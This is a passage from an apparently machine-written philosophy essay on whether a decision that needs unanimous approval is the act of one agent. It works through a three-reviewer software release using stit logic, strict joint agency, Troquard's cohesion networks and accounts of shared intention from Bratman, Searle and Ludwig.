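# Does a decision that needs every participant's approval count as the act of one agent?

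## The question, and a release that needs three approvals

Some decisions take effect only if every participant approves. Many criminal courts require all the jurors to agree before a jury can convict, and two people who own a house together usually both have to sign before they can sell it. People tend to describe such a decision as the act of a single party, as in "the jury convicted him" or "the board approved the plan." Philosophers disagree about how seriously to take these sentences. Some hold that a group agent acted, over and above the people who voted, while others hold that only the individuals acted and that talk of "the board" is shorthand. Others take positions in between, and much of the disagreement is about what it takes for anything to count as an agent.

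A company has finished a new version of its software, and three people review it. The security reviewer looks for ways an attacker could break in, the safety reviewer looks for ways the software could hurt its users, and the product reviewer checks that it does what customers expect. The release goes out if all three approve, but any one of them can stop it by refusing. If all three approve, who released the software?

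The natural answer is that the review board released the software, and Stoutland (2008) would take this at face value. He argues that only a parliament can pass a law and only a university can appoint its president, so although the members' own actions are essential, the group itself acts, and does so intentionally. Similarly, Peter French, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), says that some predicates, such as "disbanded" or "passed an amendment", can be true only of collectives. But the grammar of such sentences is weak evidence that the group is an agent. Kirk Ludwig, whose proposal appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, reads a plural subject as a way of talking about the members, who are multiple agents of a single event. On that reading, "the board released the software" can be true even if the three reviewers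 are the only agents.

### Rules, vetoes and pivotal votes

Roughly, an agent is something that acts. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) defines it somewhat more strictly, as a system that reliably acts to fulfil its desires according to beliefs that it reliably forms. A simple robot that finds bottles lying on a table and stands them upright qualifies, because it adjusts to the size, shape and position of each bottle. A sunflower that turns with the sun doesn't, because it copes with almost no variation in its circumstances. For other purposes, it is enough to define an agent as anything that has a choice between possibilities.

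An action is what an agent does, and an outcome is what results from it. The security reviewer's action is to approve, but the outcome, the software's release, also depends on the other two reviewers. A decision rule determines the outcome for every combination of votes. The company in the example uses a unanimity rule, under which a proposal passes only if every participant approves it. This rule gives each reviewer a veto, the power to block a proposal by refusing to approve it, but gives nobody the power to pass one alone. The security reviewer can stop the release whatever her colleagues do, but she needs both of them to approve it for the software to be released.

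A voter is pivotal if changing her vote alone would change the result. This depends on how the others voted, whereas a veto is a power she has however they vote. If the security and safety reviewers both refuse, each has used a veto but neither is pivotal, because the release would still fail if only one of them switched.

Under an alternative rule, any two of the three approvals are enough. Three people with two options each can vote in eight ways, and the two rules treat these eight combinations as follows.

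| Approvals | Ways to vote | Unanimity rule | Pivotal under unanimity | Two-of-three rule | Pivotal under two-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | passes | all three | passes | nobody |
| 2 | 3 | fails | the one who refused | passes | the two who approved |
| 1 | 3 | fails | nobody | fails | the two who refused |
| 0 | 1 | fails | nobody | fails | nobody |

The software is released in one of the eight cases under unanimity and in four under the majority rule. The top row, where all three approve, matters most for the question of agency. Under unanimity, the release would have failed if any one of them had withheld approval, whereas under the majority rule the other two would still have carried it. One person can guarantee that a proposal fails under unanimity, but it takes two under the majority rule.

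A unanimity rule can look like the best case for treating several people as one agent, because a proposal passes only if every member approves it. It can also look like the worst case, because any member can block the rest. Thomas Hobbes took the second view in 1651. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, he argues that a multitude becomes one person when each member authorizes a common representative. If that representative is an assembly, the majority's voice counts as the voice of all, because the opposing votes cancel out and leave the surplus uncontradicted. But where three or more members each have "a negative voice" that can undo all the affirmative ones, Hobbes concludes that "this number is no representative". People's opinions and interests differ, so such a body will often be "a mute person", particularly when the stakes are highest, and it is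 especially unfit to govern in wartime.

This argument is about deadlock, and it is strongest when the reviewers disagree. It is much less convincing when all three approve, because then nobody opposes the release. Hobbes also partly answers it himself. He writes that a court whose votes are equal has not condemned the accused and so has absolved him, and that an assembly that ties on whether to act now or later has in effect decided to wait. He is discussing tied votes, not vetoes, but a blocked release seems to work the same way, since the old version stays in use and the company waits. A software company can often accept that delay, though a government at war may not be able to.

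### What "the act of an agent" can mean

Saying that the reviewers acted as one agent could mean any of four things: that the group controlled the outcome, that its members intended the outcome together, that the group is an agent with its own judgments and aims, or that others can hold the group responsible for what happened. Small changes to the example can make some of these claims true and others false.

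Control is the thinnest of them, and it has the most exact treatment. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, work in a logic of "seeing to it that", or stit for short. An agent sees to it that something is the case when a choice of that agent guarantees it and it could otherwise have failed. They extend the idea to sets of agents, whose combined choices may guarantee what no member's choice guarantees alone. They borrow a picture from John von Neumann: one agent picks the row of a grid, another picks the column, and the outcome sits where the two meet. With three reviewers the grid becomes a cube of eight cells, one for each way of voting, and under the unanimity rule the release occupies exactly one cell. No reviewer can pick out that cell by herself. The three together can, so the three together see to it that the software goes out. (Belnap and Perloff also define strict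 joint agency, which adds that no smaller part of the set would have been enough.)

They keep reference to intention to a minimum, so people can have joint control without acting together in a richer sense. Suppose the company sends each reviewer a separate form, and none of them knows that the other two exist. All three approve. They have the same joint control over the release as before, but it would be odd to say that they intended the release together. In John Searle's best-known example on this subject, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, people in a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe could make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle attributes the difference to what they intend.

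The reviewers with separate forms resemble the people caught in the rain, except that each person in the park reaches the shelter whether or not the others do, whereas each approval is useless without the other two. Someone could reasonably argue that the reviewers acted jointly even though none of them knew it. Some philosophers accept joint action that nobody intended, and their standard example is severe environmental damage that many people cause as a side effect of pursuing their own projects. Whether this counts as shared agency is still disputed.

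Reviewers can approve a release for different reasons and still intend it together. The product reviewer might approve for the sake of sales, and the safety reviewer because the new version repairs a dangerous fault in the old one. Similarly, legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even when each side finds the other's motives unacceptable.

If the reviewers know each other, they might meet once, discuss the release, agree that it should go ahead, approve it and return to their usual jobs. Almost anyone would say they had acted together, but Pettit would still deny that they form a group agent. His own example is a set of strangers on a beach who see a child drowning and form a human chain to reach her. They share a goal and a plan, and they carry it out. But nothing about how the group is organized determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff.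 One could only guess what such helpful individuals would come up with. A church or a corporation, by contrast, has goals that outlast the occasion and procedures for working out how to pursue them when circumstances change.

We can apply the same test to the reviewers by asking what they would have done if a serious flaw had turned up an hour after they approved the release. If they met only once, there may be no fact about what the group would have done, only about what each of the three people would have done. If they sit as a standing board, with written criteria and a procedure for reopening decisions, there may well be a fact about the group. The votes on the release could be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from the votes whether the reviewers form a group agent.

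Whether the reviewers are responsible for the release is a separate question. Suppose the new version leaks customers' data. The three reviewers controlled the release, but blaming them may be unfair if a supplier had forged the test results they relied on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is blameworthy only if the matter is grave, the group had full knowledge of its guilt, and it gave the full consent of its will. The last condition involves a stronger kind of control than Belnap and Perloff's, since the group's own judgment of right and wrong must be able to affect what it does. List and Pettit don't explain what this control consists of. They reply that the puzzle is no worse for groups than for individuals, which is fair but doesn't settle whether any particular board has such control.

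A shared intention isn't enough for group blame either. Michael Bratman explains shared intention through the linked plans of individuals, and he makes clear that he is not positing a group subject that could itself be blameworthy. Virginia Held, however, argues that bystanders who watch an assault can be to blame as a group for failing to organize themselves and stop it, even though they had no procedure for making decisions. Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, goes further by denying that collective responsibility requires a group-level agent. He explains it instead through the agency of individuals. If he is right, the company's customers could hold the reviewers collectively responsible for the leak without first proving that the board is an agent.

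### Five answers, and where they part

Five positions give different answers about the reviewers. According to the logic of strict joint agency, people jointly see to an outcome, much as a single agent would, when their choices together guarantee it and every one of them is needed. Bratman's theory of shared intention explains how people act together through the intentions each of them holds, without adding a new agent. Margaret Gilbert argues that people can jointly commit, as one body, to a course that none of them can cancel alone. For List and Pettit, a group is an agent only if it forms its own judgments and aims and acts on them fairly consistently over time. A fifth position models a committee with vetoes as a single agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good.

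The accounts disagree about whether control is enough without a shared aim. Under the logic of strict joint agency, the reviewers with separate forms are joint agents, but under a theory built on shared intention they are not. The accounts also disagree about whether the group needs judgments of its own. List and Pettit require them, while Bratman can describe a joint release without them.

The order of the approvals may matter as well. Belnap and Perloff treat the members' choices as simultaneous and set aside cases of sequential effort for later. They acknowledge that they sometimes treat a real sequence as simultaneous when the order seems unimportant. In a company, though, approvals usually arrive one at a time. The product reviewer may find that the other two have already approved, and if they cannot withdraw, the release now depends on her alone. David Velleman has raised a difficulty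 about shared intention: a person can intend only what she takes to be hers to settle, but when people act together, what they do is not entirely up to any one of them. The release is plainly not up to the first reviewer alone, but it seems to be up to the last, which makes it less clear that the three settled it together.

The safety reviewer may approve because she believes the software is safe, because she trusts the security reviewer's judgment, or because her manager wants the release out this week. Her reason doesn't affect the group's control over the outcome, since a reluctant approval counts as much as an enthusiastic one. But it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to infer the board's beliefs from its votes or decide whom to blame. On Pettit's account, the members of a group agent must play their parts intentionally, at least in the weak sense of foreseeing that they contribute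 to what the group does, but they may do so unwillingly and for want of any acceptable alternative. A reviewer who signs only to keep her job can therefore still be helping a group agent to act. Three such signatures would release the software even if none of the reviewers thought it was ready.

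## The case that essential contributors act as one: strict joint agency

The logic of "seeing to it that" describes only what people's choices guarantee, so it does not distinguish grudging approval from eager approval. Belnap and Perloff use it to prove that when every member of a set is essential to an outcome, what the set does has the same logical form as a single person's action. This result gives less support than it seems to for the view that a unanimous board acts as one.

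### What it takes to see to something

The theory treats time as a tree. Each point on the tree is a moment, which is the whole state of the world at a time. Every moment has one past but may have many possible futures. A history is a complete path through the tree. The theory also matches moments across branches by time, so noon tomorrow on one branch can be compared with noon tomorrow on another.

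An agent's choice divides the possible futures into groups. When the security reviewer votes, one group contains the futures in which she approves and the other contains those in which she refuses. Every possible future belongs to exactly one group, so the groups form a partition. Her vote determines only which group the actual future belongs to. If she approves, the software goes out in some of the remaining futures but not in others, because her colleagues have yet to vote. She also can't choose now between two futures that don't diverge until later.

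The theory assumes that agents are independent, meaning that any combination of options open to different agents at the same moment occurs together in some possible future. In the review, all eight combinations of votes must therefore be possible. If the safety reviewer's form locked whenever the security reviewer approved, the assumption would fail.

If one agent can see to P and another can at the same moment see to Q, the two can together see to both. Belnap and Perloff consider an apparent exception, taken from *The Three Musketeers*. Porthos can use a few coins to repay a debt, and Athos can use the same coins to buy meals, but there isn't enough money for both. They reply that if Porthos can guarantee the repayment, Athos cannot guarantee the meals, because he needs Porthos to leave the money alone. The same reasoning applies to voting rules. If one reviewer can block a release whatever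 the others do, no other reviewer can push it through alone.

They write "agent *a* sees to it that Q" as [*a* stit: Q]. This is true at a moment *m* if there is an earlier moment *w*, the moment of choice, that meets two conditions:

- Positive condition: Q is settled true at every moment that is simultaneous with *m* and falls under the same choice of *a*'s at *w*.
- Negative condition: there is some moment after *w*, simultaneous with *m*, at which Q is not settled true.

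"Settled true" means true on every history that passes through the moment. The positive condition requires the agent's choice to be sufficient for the outcome, and the negative condition excludes things that would have happened anyway, such as tomorrow's sunrise. Suppose the product reviewer refuses under the unanimity rule. The release fails in every future in which she refuses, and it succeeds in the future in which all three approve, so she sees to it that the release fails. If she approves, she does not see to it that the software goes out, even if it does, because a colleague could have refused.

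A surprising consequence is that nobody can see to it that somebody else sees to something. A manager can't see to it that the safety reviewer sees to her own approval, because independence means that she could have refused no matter what the manager chose. People often talk this way, and Belnap and Perloff accept that what they say can be true, but look for other ways to read it. A manager who orders the reviewer to approve sees to it that she has an obligation to approve. A manager who threatens her may see to it that she either approves or gives up her job. In both cases the approval is still hers, so she remains one of the people whose choices release the software.

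### From one person to a set of people

To get a group's choice, take the choice that each member made and keep only the futures that all of these choices have in common. For a set of agents *G*, this is the intersection of the members' choices:

Choice of *G* = ⋂ (choice of *a*), for every *a* in *G*

Independence ensures that the intersection is never empty. In the review, one approval leaves open four of the eight combinations, two approvals leave two, and all three leave one.

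The sentence [*G* stit: Q] has the same two conditions as before, with the group's choice in place of the individual's. It expresses plain joint agency, in which the members together guarantee Q, and Q could have failed.

Plain joint agency allows members who contribute nothing. If a set sees to it that Q, so does every larger set that contains it, because adding people can only narrow the range of futures left open. The three reviewers and the company's receptionist therefore see to the release together. In the musketeers' version, four friends raise nine or ten coins, although three of them might have managed without d'Artagnan. More strangely, if the product reviewer refuses and her two colleagues approve, all three see to it, in the plain sense, that the release fails, even though two of them voted for the release.

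Belnap and Perloff therefore define an essential member. Agent *a* is essential to *G*'s seeing to it that Q if *G* sees to it that Q but *G* without *a* does not. Strict joint agency, which they write with a double *s*, requires every member to be essential:

[*G* sstit: Q] if and only if [*G* stit: Q] and, for every non-empty proper subset *H* of *G*, not [*H* stit: Q]

In words, the members of *G* together guarantee an outcome that could have failed to occur, and no smaller part of *G* guarantees it. This condition excludes the receptionist, because the reviewers guarantee the release without her. Under the unanimity rule, all three reviewers belong to *G*, because no two of them could have guaranteed the release.

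### Why the theorem needed a proof

In this theory, a sentence is agentive for someone if it is equivalent to saying that she sees to it that the sentence is true. "The security reviewer approves" is agentive for the reviewer because it means that she sees to it that she approves. Denials of agency are generally not agentive. For example, a stranger in another city did not block the release, but he didn't see to it that he didn't block it, because he never had a say.

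Strict joint agency means that the group sees to it that Q and no smaller part of the group does. That combination need not itself be something the group does, since it might have been luck, outside the group's control, that every member was essential. Similarly, "The security reviewer approved and it rained" is true if she approved on a wet day, but she didn't see to the rain.

Theorem 17 shows that this is not so. Let NIM, for "no inessential members", stand for the statement that no smaller part of *G* sees to it that Q. Then the following are equivalent:

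- [*G* stit: Q] and NIM
- [*G* stit: (Q and NIM)]
- [*G* stit: ([*G* stit: Q] and NIM)]

The top line defines strict joint agency, and the bottom line puts that whole definition after "*G* sees to it that". The two lines are equivalent, so strict joint agency is itself agentive for *G*.

Suppose the three reviewers release the software and all of them are essential. Take any other future in which the three vote the same way, whatever else is different about it. If two of them were enough there, those two choices would guarantee the release in every future that contains them, including the actual one. Two reviewers would then have been enough in the actual case, which contradicts the assumption. So all three are essential whenever they make these choices, which means the group's choices guarantee that everyone is essential as well as guaranteeing the release. The full proof also shows that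 the smaller set's guarantee and the whole group's must go back to the same moment of choice.

Fact 21 goes slightly further. When *G* strictly sees to it that Q, it also strictly sees to it that it strictly sees to it that Q. This rules out the possibility that part of the group arranged for the whole group to act strictly. If two reviewers could guarantee that all three strictly released the software, those two would guarantee the release itself, and the third would not be essential. Belnap and Perloff add that there is much they don't know about strict joint agency, and they leave its other logical properties open.

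### Why this does not make the board an agent

Someone could argue that the theorem settles the question. If an action is whatever makes an agentive sentence true, and "the three reviewers strictly released the software" is agentive, then they seem to have performed an action as one.

But plain joint agency is agentive too. According to Fact 11, any result about a single agent that does not depend on independence also holds for a set of agents. For a single agent, seeing to it that you see to something is equivalent to seeing to it, so the same is true of any set. The set made up of the reviewers and the receptionist also passes this test. If passing it were enough to make several people one agent, the receptionist would be part of an agent that released the software. The theorem shows that a sentence can require everyone to be essential and still be agentive, but not that being essential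 makes several people one agent.

Sets of people also differ from individuals in that two different sets can't always choose independently, because they may share a member. The security and safety reviewers can't both approve while the security and product reviewers both refuse, because the security reviewer would have to approve and refuse at once. The rule that one agent can't see to it that another agent does something also fails when sets overlap. When the product reviewer blocks a release, the three reviewers together see to it that she blocks it, because she is one of them. Companies often put the same person on several committees, so modeling each committee as an independent agent would be a mistake.

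Another difficulty is that a set has fixed members. If a new safety reviewer joins next month, the three people form a different set, though most of us would say the same board approved both releases. Belnap and Perloff chose sets for convenience, and sketch a richer language that could describe a group as its membership changes. Even in that language, what the group sees to at a given time is what its members at that time see to.

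The theory also leaves out intention, so three people who have no common aim can be strict joint agents. The theorem doesn't add an agent to the three reviewers in the model, because a group is only a selection from them. If we called every such selection an agent because it has a choice between possibilities, the review would have seven agents, since three people can form seven non-empty sets. Six of those agents would have no special connection to the board.

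### Eight ways to vote

The table gives the result of every combination of votes under the two rules, along with everyone who strictly sees to that result. A single person counts as a set with one member.

| Who approves | Unanimity: result | Who strictly sees to it | Two-of-three: result | Who strictly sees to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | passes | all three together | passes | each of the three pairs |
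| Security, safety | fails | product | passes | security and safety together |
| Security, product | fails | safety | passes | security and product together |
| Safety, product | fails | security | passes | safety and product together |
| Security only | fails | safety; also product | fails | safety and product together |
| Safety only | fails | security; also product | fails | security and product together |
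| Product only | fails | security; also safety | fails | security and safety together |
| Nobody | fails | each of the three separately | fails | each of the three pairs |

Under unanimity, the release is the strict joint act of all three reviewers. But each reviewer who refuses guarantees by herself that the release fails, so no group of two or more can strictly see to its failure. Even when all three refuse, each blocks the release separately. The board can therefore approve the release as a strict joint act but cannot reject it as one.

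Under the two-of-three rule, the strict agents are always pairs. If all three people approve, there are three pairs, and the trio is not strict because any two would have been enough. If only two approve, there is one pair. Who strictly saw to the result therefore depends on the votes as well as the rule. When the security reviewer approves under the two-of-three rule, she may belong to two strict pairs, one or none. When she approves under unanimity, she belongs to a strict trio if the others approve too, and otherwise has no part in the result.

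Belnap and Perloff discuss a queen who sends her four ladies-in-waiting to fetch some diamonds. They think the ladies can probably fulfil the order even if one of them turns out to be inessential, and that the queen should say so explicitly if she wants all four involved. Theorem 17 means she can give such an order, because the ladies could together see to what she asks. But a company that wants all three reviewers involved can't sensibly order them to strictly release the software under the two-of-three rule, because no combination of votes would make all three essential.

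A person can be essential to one set without being essential to the outcome. Belnap and Perloff call someone essential to an outcome only if she is essential to every set that sees to it. In the review, being essential to the outcome is the same as being pivotal. When all three reviewers approve under the two-of-three rule, nobody is essential to the outcome, although each reviewer is essential to two of the pairs.

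Someone can be inessential without being a mere bystander, which is Belnap and Perloff's term for a person who is essential to no set that sees to the outcome. In their example, two courtiers independently make sure that Cardinal Richelieu learns of a secret meeting. Each did enough to guarantee that he would learn of it, so neither was needed, but it would be wrong to call either a free rider. The same is true of two reviewers who both refuse to approve a release that requires unanimity, but the colleague who approved it is a mere bystander to its failure.

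### Contributors and bystanders

Under the two-of-three rule, each strict pair released the software, but it seems natural to say that all three reviewers contributed. Sergot (2021), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, allows for this in a set of slides titled *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*. He counts everyone who belongs to at least one strict set as a contributor and everyone else as a mere bystander. In his example, a bomb goes off if any two of three people press their buttons. If all three press, there are three strict pairs, so all three people are contributors.

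The definition sometimes excludes people who did what was asked of them. In another of Sergot's examples, a bomb goes off only if an officer and one of her own technicians press their buttons together. The first officer has two technicians, and the second has only one, whom they share. Suppose everyone presses except the shared technician. The first officer and her other technician set off the bomb, and the second officer contributes nothing because her only technician did not press. A company might have a similar rule that pairs each manager with particular engineers, and then a manager's approval could make no difference.

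Essential contributors can include people who did nothing. Sergot counts both those who voted to leave and those who abstained as contributors to the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. By staying at home, an abstainer ensured one vote fewer for the other side. Sergot also distinguishes mere bystanders from "impotent bystanders", and in the referendum he distinguishes people entitled to vote from everyone else. Similarly, when a release needs every reviewer's approval, a reviewer who never responds stops it as effectively as one who refuses.

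So far, contributors have come from the smallest sets that were sufficient for the result. Sergot also looks at the smallest sets that were necessary, meaning that the people outside the set would not have guaranteed the result by themselves. He proves that the two methods identify the same contributors, though they may group them differently. When all three reviewers approve under unanimity, the only sufficient set is the trio, but each reviewer is necessary by herself. When all three refuse, each reviewer is sufficient by herself, but the only necessary set is the trio, because the release would have failed unless all three had voted differently. Three refusals therefore belong to the reviewers collectively in one sense, though not in the sense that strict joint agency captures.

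*The logic of unwitting collective agency* (Sergot 2008), an earlier technical report, considers a more demanding standard under which at most one set of agents can see to a given result, whereas strict joint agency allows several. The group must guarantee the result, and for each member, the result might have been different if she had acted differently while everyone else acted as they did. In the review, this means the members must be sufficient together and each must be pivotal. The three reviewers meet this standard when they approve under unanimity, but no set meets it when all three approve under the two-of-three rule.

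Sergot illustrates this with three people holding a spring-loaded door shut when any two would be strong enough. Each pair strictly keeps it shut, but no set does so in the more demanding sense, a result he finds "quite natural and satisfactory". It is less satisfactory in the software case, where it implies that no group released the software, although three people approved it. He keeps both definitions, which seems right, because the less demanding one identifies groups that did enough and the more demanding one identifies a group whose members each made the difference.

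All of these definitions require the choices to be independent. Sergot describes someone who may jump from a high building and an onlooker who may scream, but only if the person jumps. If the jump is always fatal, the person dies in every possible future in which the onlooker screams, so without the independence assumption, the formulas wrongly count the scream as enough to bring about the death. A press officer who announces the new version only after it has gone out would create the same problem, and approvals that arrive one after another may create it too. Sergot concludes that his definitions work as intended only when the agents' actions don't causally depend on each other.

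Strict accounts of joint agency also require a guarantee, which people can seldom give. Even after three reviewers approve a release, the server might crash before the new version reaches any customers. Because of that possibility, the reviewers do not, strictly speaking, see to the release, even if no crash occurs. Belnap and Perloff suggest that an agent who can't guarantee an outcome can often guarantee that it is highly probable. Under another test, from Sergot, a person passes if she could have ensured that the outcome didn't happen, with everyone else's actions held fixed. If someone puts a vase outside and rain ruins it, she didn't guarantee the damage, but she could have prevented it by leaving the vase indoors. When every reviewer must approve, each one who approved passes this test, because her refusal would have stopped the release whether or not the server crashed.

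### Troquard's objection

The most direct objection to strict joint agency is that it never extends from a group to a larger one. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, divides existing logics into two main camps. In one, whenever a group brings something about, every larger group containing it does too, while in the other, no larger group does. He places strict joint agency in the second camp, along with José Carmo's 2010 logic. He thinks both extremes conflict with common sense about group responsibility. The responsibility of a gang or a business consortium doesn't automatically pass to every larger group, but sometimes a larger group is responsible as well.

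The two-of-three rule shows why this is a reasonable complaint. When all three reviewers approve, strict joint agency credits the release to each pair but not to the trio, although every member of the trio contributed. However, Belnap and Perloff had already noticed an intermediate case, a group that plainly sees to an outcome and contains no mere bystanders. The three reviewers form such a group, but a group that includes the receptionist does not qualify. Belnap and Perloff mention this only as a subject for further work, but it means that Troquard's objection counts much more against using strict joint agency alone than against the theory behind it.

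Troquard's own solution depends on how members help each other. One agent successfully assists another to achieve Q if the other agent tries to achieve Q, and the first brings it about that Q happens if the other tries. With E for "brings it about that" and A for "tries to bring it about that", he writes this as:

*i* assists *j* to achieve Q = Eᵢ(AⱼQ → Q) and AⱼQ

He then draws a "cohesion network", a diagram whose points are parts of the group and whose arrows run from those who help to those they help. The network can't include outsiders, and every member must appear in it as a giver or receiver of help. The whole group can't be one of the points, because the aim is to explain what the group does through its parts. A group brings about an outcome if all the help shown in one of its permitted networks actually takes place.

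His main example is three people lifting a piano, where each person helps the other two. They lift it together if all three try, and each makes sure that it will go up if the other two try. A unanimous release fits this pattern well, provided that approving counts as trying to get the software out. By approving, each reviewer makes sure that her colleagues' approvals will be enough.

A different network works for the two-of-three rule. Suppose all three approve, and draw arrows from security to safety, safety to product, and product back to security. Each approval ensures that the release will pass if the next person approves, so the three reviewers count as bringing it about together. Any two of them also count, because one arrow between them is enough. Troquard can therefore attribute the release to both a pair and the trio, which strict joint agency doesn't allow.

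Troquard's solution requires all the members to be trying to achieve their goal, in addition to having control. They don't have to share an intention or be collectively aware of the goal. For Troquard, trying is something that an outside observer attributes to a person, and it may fail. A reviewer who presses "approve" by mistake is still an essential contributor under strict joint agency, but an observer who knew about the mistake wouldn't say that she was trying to release the software. In that case the three reviewers would not have released the software together, even though it went out.

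Troquard lets the system's designer decide which networks to permit. If a company permits only the piano network, it may get a different answer about a two-of-three vote than if it also permits the circle of arrows. That flexibility is useful, but we can't determine from the logic alone whether the trio acted. Whatever networks the company permits, it can use Troquard's definitions to translate any statement about what a group brings about into statements about what individuals bring about and try to bring about. On his account, as on Belnap and Perloff's, the three reviewers can release the software together without there being a fourth agent.

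## The case for shared intention without a new agent

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern describes two factories on a river where the fish die only if both pollute. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, retell the case and point out that if both pollute, either could have saved the fish by not polluting. Suppose the two managers have never spoken, and each pollutes only to avoid the cost of treating waste. Their choices together guarantee that the fish die, and neither choice guarantees it alone, so the managers meet the definition of strict joint agency.

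A release that needs two approvals has the same structure. So anyone who thinks that essential contributors act as one has to accept that the managers killed the fish as one, although they had no common aim and no dealings with each other.

Logicians who study "seeing to it that" can reply that they never claimed this. Sergot deliberately leaves out joint intention, communication and awareness to see what can be said about collective agency without them. In one of his examples, two agents stand at opposite ends of a table holding a vase, which falls and breaks if only one of them lifts their end. He allows that an agent can bring about the breakage without knowing that the vase or the other agent exists. The agents could even be simple machines. He suggests that others can later add intention and whatever else genuine joint action involves.

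This is a good defense of the logic, but it gives up the stronger claim about the board. Because each reviewer is essential, the reviewers jointly control the release, just as the managers jointly control the fish. If the reviewers also act together in a sense that the managers don't, something other than being essential must explain the difference. Bratman, Searle and Ludwig all look for the explanation in what the individual participants intend, and none of their accounts requires an additional agent.

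### Bratman's conditions

Bratman (2014) begins with how one person plans. Once she intends to do something, she has settled what she will do and tends not to reconsider it. She has to work out how to do it, and she rules out options that conflict with it. Bratman then looks for an arrangement of several people's plans that would play a similar role among them, by coordinating what they do and giving them a framework for bargaining about how to do it.

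Each participant must intend that *we* perform the action, which is more than intending to do one's own part while expecting the others to do theirs. If the security reviewer intends that the three of them release the software, she is under rational pressure to support the whole release. She will normally help a colleague who is stuck and won't make plans that get in the way.

The intentions must also interlock, so that each person intends the result to come about partly through the others' intentions. Bratman contrasts this with someone who throws you into the trunk of his car and drives to San Francisco. The driver intends that the two of you go there, but not through your intention to go. A product reviewer who stole her colleagues' passwords and entered their approvals herself would not meet this condition either.

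Each participant must intend that they respond to one another as they go along and that their more detailed plans mesh, meaning that all the plans can succeed together. Suppose the product reviewer wants to release to every customer on Monday, while the safety reviewer wants to start with a small group. Their plans don't mesh yet, but they can still share an intention to release. Bratman requires participants to intend that their plans mesh but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, doesn't explicitly require that the plans actually do. Intending their plans to mesh gives the two reviewers a reason to work out a compromise.

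The intentions must depend on each other, so that each person keeps hers only as long as the others keep theirs. Bratman gives several possible reasons for this. People may not want to act alone, like Romeo and Juliet, they may be unable to, like piano movers, or they may have exchanged assurances. Reviewers under a unanimity rule are like the piano movers, because a reviewer who is certain that a colleague will refuse can't sensibly keep intending that they release the software. This condition also helps with Velleman's difficulty about intending what is not yours alone to settle. Bratman thinks my intention can settle that we act if it helps to sustain yours and the two together lead us to act.

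Finally, all this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In the version in Bratman's book *Shared Agency*, the participants must also believe that their intentions will succeed if they last and that those intentions depend on each other. Ludwig (2015) sets out this version in full in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*. A shared intention becomes a shared action only if it leads to the result through the participants' responses to one another.

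Every intention in this arrangement belongs to an individual participant. Bratman claims only that the conditions are sufficient for sharing an intention, not that they are necessary. He also limits himself to small groups in which nobody has authority over the rest, "duets and quartets rather than orchestras with conductors." This description covers three reviewers of equal standing but not a board whose chair can overrule the others.

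### Are ordinary intentions enough?

Searle thinks acting together requires something ordinary intentions can't supply. In *Collective Intentional Behavior from the Standpoint of Semantics*, Ludwig (2007) reports Searle's main example, a group of business school graduates who have learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each believes he will help humanity most by pursuing his own selfish interests, and sets out to do so without reference to anybody else. They all believe the others are doing the same, and that everyone believes this. They have similar goals and mutual beliefs, but according to Searle they don't intend anything collectively.

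According to Searle, people who act together have a distinct attitude, a "we-intention", that can't be broken down into intentions of the form "I intend". But a we-intention is still a state of an individual's mind, so Searle adds a new kind of attitude without adding a new agent.

Ludwig doesn't think the example requires even that. Each graduate intends to look after himself, and none of them intends that they help humanity together. A team of aid workers does intend this, so the two groups differ in what they intend, and we needn't suppose that the aid workers have a special way of intending it. Bratman similarly appeals to Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't posit more than we need. This is convincing only if we can explain "we release the software" without already assuming that the people involved act together intentionally. Otherwise the explanation would be circular. Bratman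 avoids the circle by using, in basic cases, a weak notion of "our action" that doesn't require a shared intention.

Ludwig also thinks some of Bratman's conditions have nothing to do with what makes an intention shared. In his example, a country has suffered a nuclear strike. To fire one of its missiles, three operators in separate places must each enter a code and turn a key. The strike has cut off their communications, and each has reason to think the other two may be dead. Each still intends that they launch the missile, and turns the key hoping the others are doing the same. All three are alive, and the missile launches. Ludwig says they intentionally launched it together, although they had no common knowledge and little confidence of success.

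The launch requires all three operators, just as the release requires all three reviewers. The launch shows that people can intentionally satisfy a unanimity rule together even if they can't observe or reassure one another. But they need some idea that they are doing something together. Reviewers who fill in separate forms without knowing that anyone else is involved lack that idea, so they don't share an intention.

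The missile case doesn't refute Bratman, since he offers only sufficient conditions. But Ludwig objects that a set of sufficient conditions can contain irrelevant items. Bratman's conditions would still be sufficient if they also required everyone to wear an orange hat, but the hats wouldn't help explain what a shared intention is. Ludwig has similar doubts about mutual responsiveness, because a team of saboteurs may agree to have no contact with each other in case the enemy discovers them. Requiring plans to mesh perfectly also seems too strict. Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, but misunderstand each other about where Jake should start. They still finish the house, and they seem to have painted it together intentionally.

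Ludwig's own account requires each participant to intend to contribute to their doing it in accordance with a plan they share. He requires a shared plan to exclude a case in which two color-blind painters both want to paint a house red, but each believes the other wants it green and secretly swaps the paint in the other's can. The house turns out red, as both intended, but each was trying to trick the other. The shared plan can be very general, and people can leave most of the details until later. This account seems better at identifying what is essential to a shared intention, while Bratman better describes how a good team usually works.

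### One release with three agents

Ludwig argues that a plural subject stands for several agents of one event, not for a group agent. His argument relies on an ambiguity in sentences such as "we went to college", spoken by one of two brothers. If the brothers attended different colleges in different years, the sentence describes two events with one agent each. It can also mean that they went together, in which case Ludwig takes it to describe one event with two agents.

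He explains the difference by the order in which the sentence speaks of people and events. Applied to the reviewers, the two readings are:

- Separately: for each *x* among us, there is an event *e* such that *x* is an agent of *e* and *e* is a release.
- Together: there is an event *e* such that, for each *x* among us, *x* is an agent of *e* and *e* is a release.

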